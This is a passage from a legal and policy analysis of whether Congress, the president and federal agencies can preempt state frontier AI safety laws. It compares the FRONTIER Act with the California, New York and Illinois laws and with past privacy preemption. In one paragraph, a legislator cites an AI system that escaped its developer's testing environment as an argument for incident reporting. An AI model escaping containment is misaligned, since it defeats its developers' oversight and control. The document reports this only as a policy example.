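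### Would states lose power over smaller models?

The federal duties apply only above the frontier threshold of 10^26 operations, but Section 9 refers to "an AI model" of any size and defines a developer just as broadly. Section 9 would act as a moratorium wherever a state lost a power and no federal duty replaced it.

The problem is smaller for transparency and audits than this wording suggests. Both areas concern "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks arising from a frontier developer's frontier model. A court that applied this definition would probably conclude that section 9 leaves states free to demand safety frameworks and audits from developers of smaller models. The odd result would be that states could impose these requirements on every developer except the ones they are most worried about.

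The incident reporting area has no such limit. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" in general, and although it mentions "catastrophic harm", the bill doesn't define that term. Suppose a state wanted the makers of medical AI to report malfunctions that had injured patients. If the model was below the frontier threshold, the federal act would not require a report, and section 9 might prevent the state from requiring one. The state could point to the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", and to the exception for generally applicable laws. But a heading carries little weight when the text beneath it is plain, and a rule written specifically for AI developers would be hard to fit within the exception.

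The difference between what the bill regulates and what it preempts could grow. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would administer most of the act, must review the size and spending thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them, not lower them. Yet the official must also consider advances in algorithm and hardware efficiency, which tend to reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If a dangerous model could eventually be trained with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the federal rules without a new act of Congress. A state could try to require incident reports for that model, but the developer would have a good argument that section 9 forbids the requirement.

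### Could states still set safety standards?

Section 9 concerns what developers disclose, who checks their work and which incidents they report. Read literally, it would not preempt a state law that required developers to keep model weights in a secure facility or to hold back a model that failed a safety test, because such a law would not directly regulate disclosure, checking or reporting.

On the sponsors' reading, section 9 would have a strange result: it would displace much of the milder version of the RAISE Act that New York finally adopted, but might have left in place the original version's ban on releasing certain risky models.

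A standard of this kind would be difficult to enforce, because a state could not require an outside audit or make a developer disclose its test results. If New Jersey passed its pending testing bill, S 1802, it could perhaps still require companies to test for catastrophic risk, but not to disclose the results. To find out whether a developer met the standard, a state would have to rely on leaks, on what the developer published under federal law, and on whatever the state's attorney general could obtain in an investigation.

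Developers would also argue that Congress meant to prevent state standards even though section 9 does not mention them. They could cite the second exception, which protects state rules on the use of AI only if those rules impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning development or release. That condition suggests the drafters assumed states could not impose such obligations. Developers could also rely on obstacle preemption, the doctrine that defeated the airbag claim in *Geier*. If a federally licensed body had found a model's safeguards adequate, a state ban on releasing the model would arguably frustrate the federal scheme.

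The states would answer that a condition on an exception is not itself a prohibition, and that the only prohibition in section 9 is limited to three subjects. According to the sponsors' summary, the section "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", which supports the states' reading. On the text alone, the states have the better argument, but confirming it would take years of litigation. A savings clause for state safety standards, or an express ban on them, would settle the question much sooner.

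### What would the bill put in place of the state laws?

On most points, the FRONTIER Act would require more of the largest developers than any of the three states does. The table compares the main duties.

| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
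| Very large developer | no such tier | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Content of the safety framework | topics listed in the statute | topics listed in the statute, plus minimum requirements set by regulation |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | reportable only if someone dies or is injured | always reportable |
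| Yearly audit of compliance | Illinois only, from 2028 | all large developers, starting within a year of enactment |
| Outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | none | very large developers, at least every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Whistleblower protection | in California's and Illinois's acts | none |

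The two definitions of a large developer would cover somewhat different companies. A young laboratory that spends billions on training but sells little would count as a large developer under the federal act but not under the state laws. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and a modest AI budget would need a safety framework in all three states but not under the federal act, which would still require it, as a frontier developer, to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

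The federal definition of an incident would close the most obvious gap in the state laws, because a developer would have to report any theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, argued for the bill in July by citing an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. She called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The public would still learn little, because the reports would be confidential and the yearly account to Congress would contain only anonymized totals.

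#### Independent verification

The bill's yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and both test only whether a company has followed its framework. For very large developers, the bill adds an assessment of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which no state requires.

Each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a license, the organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would then assess the developer against a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet this standard if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A very useful model could therefore pass with a level of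 risk that would disqualify a less useful one. Both the benefits and the risk are hard to estimate, and the verifier's choice of method could easily decide the outcome.

The verifier would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another 7 days to say whether it considered that adequate. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the verifier later concluded that a favorable finding no longer held, it would have 7 days to report that.

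The bill does not generally require a developer to make the corrections. It leaves it to the Under Secretary to decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory, so much of the system's strength would depend on an official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. The developer would also choose its verifier and presumably pay it, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. But a verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. Victims of a catastrophe would have little recourse against a licensed verifier, because the bill makes it immune from suit except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

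#### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings based on the facts at that time. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Violating an order would carry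 a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

This section would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from limiting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The restriction does not mention states.

#### Enforcement by the states

State attorneys general could still sue, but they would be enforcing federal law. Any of them could opt in to receive developers' reports and could then seek civil penalties or an injunction, after notifying the U.S. Attorney General where feasible. A state could not sue over a violation if the U.S. Attorney General already had, and a pending state suit would be suspended if the U.S. Attorney General later sued over the same violation.

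States that have no frontier law would gain from this, because the attorney general of Ohio or Texas, for example, could sue a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. The penalties would also be heavier. A violation lasting 30 days could bring a penalty of $30 million, while California, New York and Illinois could together recover at most $3 million for a first violation. The bill does not expressly stop several states from suing over the same violation if the federal government does not act, so it would not fully remove the duplicate enforcement that makes the current laws look like a patchwork. But states would lose the power to decide what developers' duties are.

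#### What the bill leaves out

Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act has no protections for whistleblowers. It would also give employees only a limited way to report violations. Anyone, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary, but a company that quietly ignored its own framework would not have caused such an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* overstates this gap when it objects that employees would have no avenue to report a violation. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that nothing in the bill would protect an employee from being fired after making a report.

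The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would probably survive section 9 on any reading, because they govern how a company treats its staff, while the transparency area covers disclosures "by a developer". Employees in states without such rules would have to rely on whatever other laws protect them.

The bill is also more lenient about false statements. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. The bill penalizes a developer's false statements only in a transparency report (if the developer knows the statement is inaccurate), a large developer's registration statement, and the report a very large developer sends to the Under Secretary after each outside assessment.

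### Where the proposals stand

*US HB9925* (2026), a page on the legislative tracker LegiScan, showed that by early September the FRONTIER Act had seen no action since the day it was introduced, when it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. The bill as introduced still contains the ceiling. In July, Trahan praised it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard". Four months later she switched to a floor, and Targeted News Service carried her announcement that the full text would follow. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 29 that the text was still unpublished.

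The SAFE AI Act is at a similar stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy said the proposal "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

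If the federal duties stay as they are in H.R. 9925, replacing the ceiling with a floor would make only a limited difference to existing state laws. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72-hour one, the states' definitions of an incident are narrower, and Illinois's audit would duplicate the federal one. The states' stricter rules on false statements would survive, and so might New York's requirement for a framework "in detail". A floor would matter much more for future state laws, such as the mandatory safety standards that California is preparing. The new texts will also need to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective. That comparison is difficult when, for example, a state's audit is broader but less frequent.

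The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, having won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to Mesa (2026) in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. Trahan, who sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, will be in the majority, and Obernolte will be in the minority. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

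Democrats cannot pass a floor alone, however. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats, with 54 seats, would need six Republicans. President Trump, whose administration asked for a minimally burdensome national standard, could also veto a floor. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 35 Republicans in the House and up to 13 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted to override.

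## Can Washington override state AI laws without a new statute?

While Congress debated, President Trump tried to restrain state AI laws using existing executive powers. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which gave instructions to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two independent agencies (Federal Register, 2025). In the year since, federal lawyers have taken part in two lawsuits over state AI laws, neither of which concerns a frontier safety law.

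### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal laws priority over state law. An executive order is instead an instruction from the president to executive branch officials, and it can change what a state may do only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to carry out an international court's judgment about Mexican citizens on death row, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because neither a statute nor the treaties behind the judgment allowed the president to make the judgment binding domestic law on his own.

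Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given them. Each part of the order therefore depends on an older statute, usually one Congress wrote without AI in mind. The order calls for legislation, presents its measures as a stopgap "until such a national standard exists", and requires officials to carry them out consistently with existing law.

### The litigation task force and the Commerce Department's list

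The order told the Attorney General to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It cites no statute for this and needs none, since the Attorney General already represents the United States in court. The task force dates from January 9, 2026, when the Attorney General announced it to staff in a memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). (The department's newer task force on AI misuse is a separate body. According to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, it coordinates the department's own criminal and civil enforcement.)

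A lawsuit does not displace a state law until a court rules against that law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a sequence in which the Commerce Department refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction, though the order also allows suits against laws that Commerce has not referred. A challenge to a frontier AI law would be most likely to fail at the injunction step. The order suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws, but federal law has no general rules on frontier safety for SB 53 to conflict with.

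The order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. As authority, it cites the statute that sets out the functions of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's telecommunications agency. That statute does not let the department override state laws, and the law firm Baker Botts advised companies that the list would not invalidate any law by itself. The list still matters because other parts of the order depend on it.

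The order requires the list to include laws that may compel AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 consist largely of disclosure and reporting duties, so they are obvious candidates. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the department had missed its deadline, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, said the list was still unpublished in June.

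### Broadband money

The order's main financial threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion federal fund for extending internet service. About $21 billion remained after the states planned their networks, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026). The order told Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment funds", "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It also told other agencies to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received the money.

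The qualification about federal law matters because an agency can add its own conditions to grants only where the statute lets it. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress may attach conditions if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the spending. Congress created BEAD in 2021 to connect homes and businesses to the internet, and the provisions the order cites do not mention AI laws. The order instructs Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband networks and the AI applications that run on them. That connection is weak for a frontier law, since requiring OpenAI to report the theft of a model's weights has very little to do with laying broadband cable.

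Even a valid condition would not preempt anything, because a state could turn down the money and keep its law. It could still pressure states, especially those with many unconnected homes and no large AI companies.

So far the states have faced more uncertainty than pressure. By June, Commerce had not issued the notice containing the AI condition, the Washington Legal Foundation reported. In September, NTIA invited applications for some unused funds to reach places that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). At the end of that month, the states were still waiting to learn how they could use the rest (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). California accepted BEAD funding in November but disputed federal conditions affecting its rules on net neutrality and basic telephone service (Neenan, *California Accepts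 BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). It would probably respond similarly to an AI condition.

### The requests to the FCC and the FTC

The order's instruction to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is the one most relevant to the state frontier AI laws. It directs the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order cites no statute that would authorize such a standard.

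The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and training a model doesn't make a company a telephone carrier. The agency lost a similar argument in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), when a federal appeals court struck down its attempt to bar all state net neutrality rules. The court reasoned that an agency without the authority to regulate a subject also lacks the authority to stop states from regulating it. The FCC's 90 days to act begin only when Commerce publishes its list, so Commerce's delay has held up this part of the order too.

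The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least has a broad statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The order called on the agency to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, and took comments until the end of the month.

According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the theory, users generally expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company that steers the system's outputs away from what they expect may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with state law. The FTC concludes that such a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", and gives Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example.

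This argument has several weaknesses. Steptoe notes that the FTC presents the statement as guidance, not a rule, so a court would not have to follow it. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2026), says the FTC is concerned with outputs that companies distort toward undisclosed objectives. A company could presumably comply with both laws by disclosing the adjustment. The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its allies objected in comments that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

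The theory would not apply to the frontier laws even if it succeeded, because they do not prescribe a model's answers. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is withholding a truthful output, but that refusal is the developer's choice rather than a state requirement, and few users would feel deceived by it.

### The two lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI brought both cases in which the federal government has taken part. The first concerned Colorado's SB 24-205, which would have required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued in the federal district court in Denver on April 9, 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* called AI systems "promising instruments of enlightenment and free expression".

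On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join the suit. It claimed that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that this was the administration's first court action against a state AI law.

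The law changed before the court ruled on that claim. On April 27, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who expected the legislature to amend or replace the law. Under the order, xAI would seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or legislation, according to HR Dive (2026). By July, Colorado had repealed the law (Sequeira, 2026, in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The federal government got the result it wanted, but its lawsuit was only partly responsible, since legislators were already considering a replacement.

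In the second case, xAI sued in the federal district court in Minnesota in July, arguing that the state's ban on AI tools that "nudify" photographs of real people violated the First Amendment. On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party. According to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the department took no position on whether to block the law, but argued that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

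On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban, finding that xAI had not shown it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reported. He based that finding partly on xAI's waiting almost three months after the law's passage to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026)). He did not decide the free speech question. On October 2, the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, suspended the ban while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it provides almost no evidence of how the judges view state AI laws.

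The claim against Colorado would not work against SB 53, which does not address discrimination between groups. To challenge a frontier AI law, the Justice Department would need another theory. The executive order suggests arguing that state AI laws burden interstate commerce or that compelled disclosures violate the First Amendment.

### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits what states may do when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The order relies on this doctrine in asserting that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

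The doctrine's central rule is that a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states, and the frontier laws do not do so. California's rules fall mostly on companies based in California, and New York and Illinois treat local developers the same as those in San Francisco. The New York and Illinois laws comply with the rule even though most of the companies they regulate are based elsewhere. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred oil producers from running gas stations, even though Maryland had no oil producers of its own and the whole burden fell on out-of-state companies.

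A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test of *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes within the state so that the boxes would identify them as Arizona fruit. The grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant, although it already had one across the border in California. The Court found that Arizona's interest in its reputation for good cantaloupes did not justify the expense.

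Companies had relied on a third argument, that a state law is void if in practice it controls business conducted elsewhere. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The state produces almost no pork, so the cost of changing barns fell on farmers in places like Iowa and North Carolina. All nine justices rejected the idea that such effects make a law void almost automatically. Many ordinary state laws affect behavior in other states, and the Court read its older cases as concerning laws that favored local businesses.

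Five justices voted to dismiss the farmers' *Pike* claim, but for different reasons. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan kept the *Pike* test but thought the farmers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. The other four would have let the claim continue.

If a developer trains its model in Texas and sells access to it in New York, New York's requirement that it publish and follow a safety framework affects how engineers in Texas test the model and guard its weights. That out-of-state effect alone is no more of a legal problem than California's effect on barns in Iowa.

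The developer could point out that California regulated pork sold in California, while the frontier laws define a frontier developer by what it has trained rather than what it sells in the state. *Ross* left room to challenge a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025) reports that the Eighth Circuit has since used similar reasoning against a Minnesota law on generic drug prices, because it regulated sales "wholly outside of Minnesota". The decision does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, but a developer would cite it.

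This argument would be strongest for a laboratory that trained a model in Texas, used it only in its own offices and sold nothing in New York. New York would have to argue that the model still endangers its residents, since an escaped model or a thief who stole its weights could harm them from anywhere. Courts have not settled whether that danger is enough. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by applying its law only to companies that offer a model in the state, but the law would then miss developers that keep their most dangerous models to themselves. The largest developers sell in every state, so they would struggle to claim they have no connection with New York.

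A challenge under *Pike* looks weak as well. Developers can write one framework and one incident report for all three states, and the expense is small relative to their revenue. The laws are meant to prevent mass deaths, a stronger interest than the one in *Pike*, which was protecting the reputation of Arizona melons. An opponent would reply that the benefits are speculative because nobody knows whether a published framework prevents disasters.

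The balance could shift if state laws conflicted. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck driving between the two states would have had to stop and change them. Developers would have a comparable case if two states required incompatible safeguards for the same model.

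Congress could also end this kind of challenge by setting a federal floor that clearly authorizes stricter state laws, because the doctrine restrains states only where Congress has not approved what they are doing.

### Can a state make developers talk about risk?

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people or companies to speak, as well as laws that silence them. The objection to the frontier laws is that they make developers publish opinions on a disputed subject. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon, and about when its abilities become dangerous. A law that makes a company take a public position on these questions, and fines it if the state considers the position misleading, may have to pass the strictest level of judicial review, which few laws survive.

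Some recent decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California support the objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that the state probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, it objected to a law that made online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. In 2023, it ruled that California could not require a cancer warning for glyphosate, the weedkiller at issue in *Durnell*, because the science was too contested for the warning to count as plain fact.

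The states can first cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court applied a much more lenient test to factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own services. A state may require such a disclosure if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome. The states can add that the glyphosate law dictated what companies had to say, while an AI developer writes its own framework and may state in it that the risk is low. They can also distinguish the social media cases because those reports concerned how companies treated lawful speech, while AI developers would report factual events such as stolen weights and cyberattacks.

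The states' case is stronger for some duties than for others. An incident report mostly describes events and goes to a government office, much like a report of a chemical spill. A ban on materially false statements resembles ordinary fraud law. The duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk is the hardest to defend, because it requires a judgment and is directed at the public.

A developer that wanted a court to strike down a whole law before anyone had enforced it would also have to show, under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office relied on this rule against xAI. If SB 53's incident reporting requirement and ban on false statements are valid, a challenge to the whole law would probably fail, though a challenge to the risk assessments alone might succeed.

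The First Amendment binds Congress too. If it bars California from requiring a safety framework, it also bars Congress from requiring one through the FRONTIER Act, and it would also be an obstacle to the FCC disclosure standard proposed in the executive order. A developer might use this objection to avoid disclosure altogether, but it isn't a reason to prefer a federal disclosure rule to a state one.

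### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

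The accord cannot preempt state law because it is not a statute, a regulation or a treaty, and companies cannot release themselves from state law by making promises to the president. The Supreme Court has let some presidential agreements displace state law, but those were with foreign governments. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court held that agreements with Germany and other countries over Nazi-era claims preempted a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the war. The Court relied on the president's authority over foreign affairs, which does not extend to an arrangement with domestic companies.

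The accord could still affect state law if the states allowed it to. California and New York, for example, can accept suitable federal guidance in place of their own incident reporting rules. The companies' minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027, but they concern internal controls. The state offices will therefore have nothing to accept unless the government also issues guidance on reporting incidents.

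## What happened in privacy, where Congress has used both floors and ceilings?

Congress has regulated privacy one industry at a time since 1970, and its treatment of state law has varied. It set floors for medical records and bank customers' data, and ceilings for spam and parts of credit reporting. It passed no general law on stolen data or on most of what companies collect online, leaving the states to write their own. These approaches can be compared only cautiously, because Congress did not choose among them at random. Industries had the most reason to lobby for a ceiling when a strict state law was about to apply to them.

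### Two floors and two ceilings

| Statute | Subject | Effect on stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA, 1996) | medical records | leaves them in force |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | financial companies' customer data | leaves them in force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (1970, amended in 1996 and 2003) | credit reports | displaces them on listed subjects, with exceptions for some older laws |
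| CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | commercial email | displaces them, except for rules against falsity or deception |

Under HIPAA's privacy rule, a hospital may send a patient's records to another doctor for treatment without the patient's consent. Minnesota law generally requires written consent, and because HIPAA preserves state privacy rules that are "more stringent" than its own, hospitals there usually have to get it.

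Gramm-Leach-Bliley lets a bank share a customer's data with unaffiliated companies unless the customer objects. This rule is a floor, so California was able to pass a law in 2003 requiring the bank to get the customer's consent first. The same law let customers stop a bank from sharing data with its own affiliates. Banks challenged this part under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets a ceiling by reserving the regulation of sharing among affiliates to federal law. In 2005, a federal appeals court agreed with the banks about data used to judge whether someone should get credit, insurance or a job. It let California keep the rule for other data in 2008.

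The Fair Credit Reporting Act began as a floor. In 1996, Congress gave lenders new duties to report accurately and barred states from regulating a list of subjects, such as how quickly a credit bureau must investigate a disputed entry. The bar was set to expire on January 1, 2004, which would have let states pass stricter laws on those subjects again, much as the draft Great American AI Act would have done after three years.

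Congress made the ceilings permanent in December 2003, four weeks before they would have lapsed. The same act gave consumers a free credit report every year and new protections against identity theft. Seven states already required free reports, so Congress was partly extending their rule to the other forty-three. The deadline probably helped consumers, because lenders needed a new law by the end of the year and had a reason to accept consumer protections in return. They lost that reason once the ceilings were permanent.

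States kept experimenting on subjects the list did not cover. California was the first to let people freeze their credit files to stop thieves from opening accounts in their names, and other states followed. In 2018, Congress made freezes free nationwide and preempted the state rules on them. The limits of the list are still in dispute. Several states bar credit bureaus from reporting medical debts, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has changed its view of what the federal act preempts. It read the act narrowly in 2022 and then, under a new administration in 2025, read the same wording broadly.

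In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, Fitzgerald (2026) told a House subcommittee that ceilings are "an aberration" in privacy and consumer protection law, and that floors have not produced a wave of state laws. She spoke for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Her list of floors includes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which is only partly a floor, but her other examples support her. Many of them are narrow, though, and a state has less reason to add to a federal law on video rental records than to one on everything a company collects online.

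### What did the floor for medical records cost?

Critics of HIPAA's floor usually complain that differing state consent rules make it harder for hospitals to exchange records. *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker 2009) tested a related claim, that state laws restricting what hospitals may disclose discourage them from adopting electronic records. It compared adoption across states and over time as these laws varied, and estimated that the laws cut adoption by up to 25%. Electronic records are worth more to a hospital when it can exchange them with others nearby, and the privacy laws reduced that benefit.

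This burden is substantial, but it comes from strict rules rather than from differences between states. If Congress had imposed Minnesota's consent rule nationwide, hospitals would have had a single standard but the same difficulty exchanging records. A lenient ceiling would have removed the burden, along with whatever privacy the state laws protected. The study did not estimate the value of that privacy.

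Idris Adjerid and colleagues (2016) found a more favorable result in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, a study of the regional exchanges that hospitals use to share records. Privacy rules alone tended to hold the exchanges back. But among states that offered incentives for setting them up, only those that also required patient consent saw a net increase in working exchanges. One explanation is that patients and hospitals were more willing to take part where the law had settled the question of consent. If so, a strict state rule may help or hinder the exchange of records, depending on what else the state does. If Congress had set a ceiling in 1996, states could not have learned this by trying stricter consent rules.

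### Did the ceiling on spam laws reduce spam?

By 2003, more than thirty states had laws on spam. California's newest, due to take effect on January 1, 2004, would have been the strictest. It would have required advertisers to get a recipient's permission before sending commercial email and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and it took effect the day California's law would have.

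The federal CAN-SPAM Act lets advertisers email anyone until that person asks them to stop. It requires honest subject lines and a working way to opt out, and it gives internet providers, but not ordinary recipients, a right to sue. The preemption clause (text from GovInfo) overrides state laws written specifically for commercial email, except for their bans on falsity or deception. It also leaves in place state laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass and contract law, and state laws on fraud and computer crime.

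The exception for deception is narrower than it looks. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act preempted an Oklahoma law insofar as it penalized trivial errors in an email's header. The judges reasoned that a state could otherwise use a rule against falsity to recreate the strict liability Congress had rejected.

Congress had a good argument for uniformity. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so an honest advertiser could not tell which state's law applied to a message. To be safe, advertisers would have had to follow the strictest state law for every message, and California's law would then have governed email advertising nationwide.

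The ceiling gave advertisers a single rule, but the rule did very little about spam. *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found no observable effect on the amount of spam sent and received, or on how much of it came from within the United States. It also measured spam's compliance with three of the act's requirements, which fell for one and did not change for the other two. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reported that, in data from MX Logic, a company that studied spam, the share of spam complying with the act never exceeded 7%, and in the third year it never reached 1%.

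Monthly totals from a later analysis of about 5.5 million spam messages, received between March 1998 and November 2013, show no obvious break in January 2004, when the act took effect, or in May 2008, when new opt-out rules arrived (LSE 2015). Enforcement seems to have mattered more than the act itself. *Deterring Spammers*, a journal article on the same messages, compared the monthly totals with thirteen measures of enforcement taken from news reports. Prosecutions, convictions and long jail sentences preceded less spam, while short jail sentences preceded more. These are only correlations, and newspapers do not cover every case, but they suggest that a uniform rule without much enforcement will not change the behavior of people who already ignore the law.

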